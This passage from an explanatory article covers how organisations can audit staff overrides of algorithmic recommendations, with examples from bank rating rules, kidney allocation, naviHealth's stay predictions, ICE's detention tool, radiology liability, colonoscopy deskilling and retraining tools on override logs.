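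| The model got worse | Most staff depart more, starting with an update or a change in the data | Run the old and new versions on the same stored inputs, and have a panel judge the cases where they differ |
| The cases changed | The rate for each type of case stays steady | Recalculate the expected number from the month's mix |
| New staff joined | Experienced staff depart as often as before | Give both groups the same planted cases |
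| The screen changed | The rate jumps on the day of the release | Show a random half of the staff the old screen |
| An incentive changed | Final choices move but pre-advice judgements don't | Read the targets, bonus rules and managers' instructions from the weeks before |

Almost any breach will fit at least one row of this table, so a manager who doesn't want to act can usually find an excuse. The office should therefore decide in advance how it will respond to a breach. It might commit to checking the version log and the case mix within a week, and to doubling the panel's sample if neither explains the change. If staff catch fewer than half of the planted errors, it might stop using the tool for complex buildings until somebody finds out why. The same rules should apply when the rate falls below 6%, which could be the first sign that staff have stopped checking.

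### How banks track overrides

Banks have done a version of this for years. The Basel framework, international banking standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lets some banks rate borrowers with their own models. The ratings help determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses. An officer who replaces a poor rating with a good one can therefore make a loan cheaper for the bank, so supervisors have reason to watch overrides.

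The chapter on these ratings, in force since January 2023, requires banks to identify overrides, name the people responsible for approving them, and separately track how overridden ratings perform. Banks must also monitor cases where staff altered the inputs or excluded a variable. That would cover the caseworker in the earlier example, who changed her entries until the tool gave the answer she wanted. Someone who does not stand to benefit from the loan must complete or approve the ratings of companies and other large borrowers. The bank must keep a record of each such rating's date, method, key data and author, along with the timing and circumstances of any default.

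Tracking overridden loans separately reveals errors that a grade's combined default rate can hide. Suppose officers upgrade 100 borrowers from a grade with a predicted default rate of 4% to one with a predicted rate of 2%, and 3 of them default. The officers were right that these borrowers were safer than the model predicted, but they overestimated how much safer. If the better grade already held 1,900 borrowers who defaulted at 2%, the combined rate would be 2.05%, and nobody would notice the error. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA) describes this pattern and suggests adjusting the bank's estimates for it. The rules quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, a wiki page that cites EU banking law, also have banks compare the model's performance before and after overrides.

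Overrides that end in a refusal leave no repayment record to track. *Model Management Best Practices*, by the US credit-scoring company FICO, suggests that when many applicants are refused this way, the lender approve a small portion of them to see whether the refusals were justified. A bank loses some money on bad loans by doing this but can usually afford it.

US supervisors now say less about overrides than Basel does. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, never mentions overrides. It advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, and a bank could choose to apply that advice to overrides. The guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes simple rule-based tools and generative AI.

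The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned in its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models that excessive overrides could undermine the models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that guidance. By contrast, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) tells banks to analyse why staff override a model, assess whether the model's weaknesses are the cause, and report overrides to the board.

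### Kidneys placed out of sequence

The US organ-matching system, which is rule-based, keeps one of the most complete public records of departures. When a donor dies, the system applies national allocation rules to produce a ranked list of compatible patients, called a match run. An organ procurement organisation, which recovers organs and finds recipients, then offers the kidney to each patient's hospital in turn. A hospital can refuse an offer. The procurement organisation can also skip patients and place the kidney with someone further down the list, usually because it fears the kidney will deteriorate before anyone near the top accepts it. The match-run data record offers, refusals, acceptances and bypassed patients.

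The *New York Times* reported in February 2025 that procurement organisations had placed organs out of sequence, skipping patients, in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the share a few years earlier. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, has directed the network to bring the practice under control.

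The government also wants fewer organs to be wasted, which may have the opposite effect. HealthDay's *New Federal Plan Aims to Use More Donor Organs, Improve Transplant Safety* (2026) describes a proposed rule under which procurement organisations would have to track "medically complex" organs better and could lose their role if they underperform. An organisation at risk of losing its contract has a strong reason to place a medically complex kidney with whichever hospital will take it.

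To judge one of these departures, an auditor needs to know whether the kidney would have gone to waste in the normal sequence. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, offer a way to estimate this. They trained models on match-run data to predict whether a patient within the first 100 offers would accept a given kidney. They then set a threshold by comparing two costs. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence costs 1, and needlessly skipping people on the list costs β. If p is the chance of an early acceptance, leaving the sequence makes sense when

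p ≤ 1 / (1 + β)

If wasting a kidney is twice as bad as an unnecessary bypass, β is 0.5 and the threshold is two thirds. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad would set the threshold at one half and approve fewer bypasses. The data can't determine β, but if an auditor publishes the value used, others can see what they are disagreeing about.

At the two-thirds threshold, their most accurate model flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 better-quality kidneys that nobody accepted within 100 offers, along with 1,870 that someone did accept. About 36% of the flagged kidneys therefore didn't need to leave the sequence, so an auditor who used the model as a standard would excuse quite a few needless bypasses.

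The model has two other weaknesses as a standard. A kidney accepted at offer 150 counts as hard to place, even though a patient receives it. Pollack and colleagues also excluded donors whose kidneys were allocated out of sequence, because they wanted to model the normal process, so the training data lacked the kind of case an auditor wants to judge. They cite evidence that recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys differ socioeconomically from other recipients. An audit should therefore record who received each kidney as well as whether it went unused.

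### Staff under pressure to match the tool

Staff may change how often they depart from recommendations once they know someone is counting. The best-known example is naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that managed rehabilitation care for older patients on private Medicare plans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need to stay in a nursing home. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%.

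For a predicted stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is about 5. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. If it applied to an average, a case manager who gave one patient four extra days would have had to cut them from other patients' stays. In either case, close agreement between stays and predictions would not show whether the predictions were right. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

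Families of patients sued in November 2023. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let two proceed: breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. The complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against denials. The press has often quoted this figure as the algorithm's error rate, but the true rate could be far lower, because only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint, and they probably have the strongest cases.

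An organisation can reduce this pressure by keeping departure rates out of pay and performance reviews. It can instead judge people on planted cases, where agreeing with a wrong recommendation counts against them.

### A tool changed to match its users

A departure rate can also fall because someone changes the recommendations. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a points-based tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to help officers decide whether to detain people during their immigration cases. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the tool's option to recommend release. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, ICE's New York office released about 47% of people it rated low-risk between 2013 and mid-2017, and about 3% over the next two years.

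Suppose the old tool recommends releasing 100 people, and an officer detains 60 of them. The log shows 60 departures. If the agency rewrites the tool to recommend detention for all 100 and the officer makes the same choices, the log shows 40. If the officer then detains everybody, the log shows none, and an auditor who looked only at the departure rate would find perfect agreement.

The remedy is to keep running the old version in the background, without showing officers its output, and compare their choices with the advice from both versions. The auditor would then see that officers had moved further from the original advice while appearing to follow the tool more closely. This requires the agency to store its inputs and keep the old rules, so an outside auditor should hold a copy.

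### Disagreements that reach a courtroom

A doctor may follow advice she doubts because her disagreement would be on file if the patient sued. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested whether this worry is reasonable by giving mock jurors a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong weakened the effect.

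The participants read short descriptions and were not real jurors, so the size of the effect in court is unknown. The direction seems plausible, though, and it would distort some departures more than others. A radiologist risks a lawsuit by dismissing a correct AI warning, but probably not by ordering a needless scan because of a false alarm. Doctors would then tend to accept warnings and depart mainly when the AI classifies a patient as healthy.

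A hospital can't promise its doctors that a court will never see the log, but it can make sure the log includes the tool's known false-alarm rate at the time of each decision. A doctor who dismissed a warning from a tool whose warnings are false nine times out of ten could then show why that was reasonable.

### Testing people without the tool

People may also lose the skill they need to depart well from AI recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before clinics began using AI routinely, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. Afterward, they found one in 22.4%.

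This was a before-and-after comparison, so the patients may have differed, and Sánchez treats the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof. But a clinic that measured its results only with the AI on might miss such a loss. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also covers, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The same clinic could show both effects, doing better than before until the software failed or missed something.

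Loss of skill would be hard to see in a departure log. Doctors who had forgotten what to look for would probably depart from the tool's recommendations less often, and a manager could take this as a sign that the tool had improved. Testing doctors periodically without the tool measures their skill directly.

Recorded procedures with known findings suit such a test better than ordinary patients do, because every doctor can judge the same recordings and no patient is at risk. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% reliably with ordinary patients, a clinic would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period, and those patients would go without help that seems to work. The clinic should run the first test before it introduces the tool, so that it has a baseline for later tests.

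Judgements that people make before seeing the AI's advice can serve as a continuous test of their unaided skill, with no extra work if the log already includes them. They probably understate that skill, since a doctor who knows that the AI's advice is coming has less reason to look carefully.

### Retraining on departures

So far the log has served to check the tool and its users. Singh and colleagues make a strong case for using it to train the tool as well. Developers usually teach AI systems human preferences by paying people to choose between two answers, and nobody finds out later which answer was better. A doctor who overrides a recommendation is an expert treating a real patient, whose outcome eventually appears in the record. If she changes a dose from 10 mg to 5 mg, the log shows that the recommendation was wrong and in which direction. The data also cost little because they come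 from normal work. Singh and colleagues estimate that 50 clinicians would generate 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months, though they offer this only as an illustration.

They also have an answer to the problem of the nurse practitioner who doubted his own skill. Their system sorts departures into five types: the clinician knew something the system didn't, disagreed on the merits, lacked time or staff, had to follow a local protocol, or lacked the skill to act on the advice. Only disagreements on the merits count in full towards changing the recommendations. Each clinician's choices also get a weight,

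β = β₀ + β₁κ

where κ is the clinician's estimated capability in that field, from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are positive constants.

The trouble is that the system estimates a clinician's capability, κ, by how well its own model predicts her choices, so clinicians whose choices match the model's predictions gain influence over it. Suppose the model is wrong about some group of patients, and eight clinicians follow its recommendations while two correctly reject them. With equal weights, the two have 20% of the influence. If β₀ is 0.2, β₁ is 1, and the system rates the eight at 0.9 and the two at 0.2, the weights become 1.1 and 0.4. The two then have only about 8% of the influence because they disagreed with the model, even though they were right.

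Even without this loop, a tool that learns from departures will learn the mistakes among them. In the invented results below for 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, the retrained tool copies the staff's final choices exactly.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors | 100 | 70 |
| Tool's errors that staff correct | 90 | 0 |
| Right advice that staff reject | 60 | 0 |
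| Departure rate | 15% | 0% |
| Wrong final choices | 70 | 70 |

The tool's accuracy has risen only from 90% to 93%, but its agreement with staff has risen from 85% to 100%, so anyone who reads agreement as accuracy will think the tool has become perfect. The public has gained nothing, because the final choices are the same as before. The log used to record 60 mistakes as departures, where an auditor could have found them, but those mistakes are now part of the tool's advice.

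The table shows why a low override rate isn't enough to conclude that a tool's problems are solved. Singh and colleagues would count a falling rate as progress, and they suggest that the problem is "approximately solved" for a field once capable and less capable clinicians both rarely override the tool. But they also describe a failure similar to the one in the table. If clinicians in one organisation refer too few patients to heart specialists, the tool learns to stop suggesting referrals. Clinicians can't override a suggestion the tool no longer makes, so the log never contains the evidence that would bring it back.

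Their safeguard is to test each retrained model on cases held out of training and reject it if its preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. Whether this works depends on where the right answers come from. The retrained tool in the table will score 100% if the held-out cases come from the same log and the staff's choices serve as the right answers. If an outside panel or later outcomes supply the answers, it will score 93%, revealing the 70 errors. Using outcomes brings back the problems described in the earlier sections, because doctors choose treatments partly by how ill the patient is. Singh and colleagues accept that the check is limited by the quality of the causal analysis behind it.

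Held-out cases can also bring back suggestions the tool has dropped, if some of those cases come from the groups it no longer flags. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally showing clinicians such suggestions. For the heart patients, this would mean suggesting a referral in a small random sample of the cases where the new model does not recommend one, and having a specialist review what happened.

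A held-out set also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it to choose between versions. If they try 20 retrained versions that are all really 93% accurate and keep whichever scores best on 200 cases, luck alone could raise the winner's score to about 96%. The auditor should keep a second set that the developers never see, and use it only to test the version they have already chosen.
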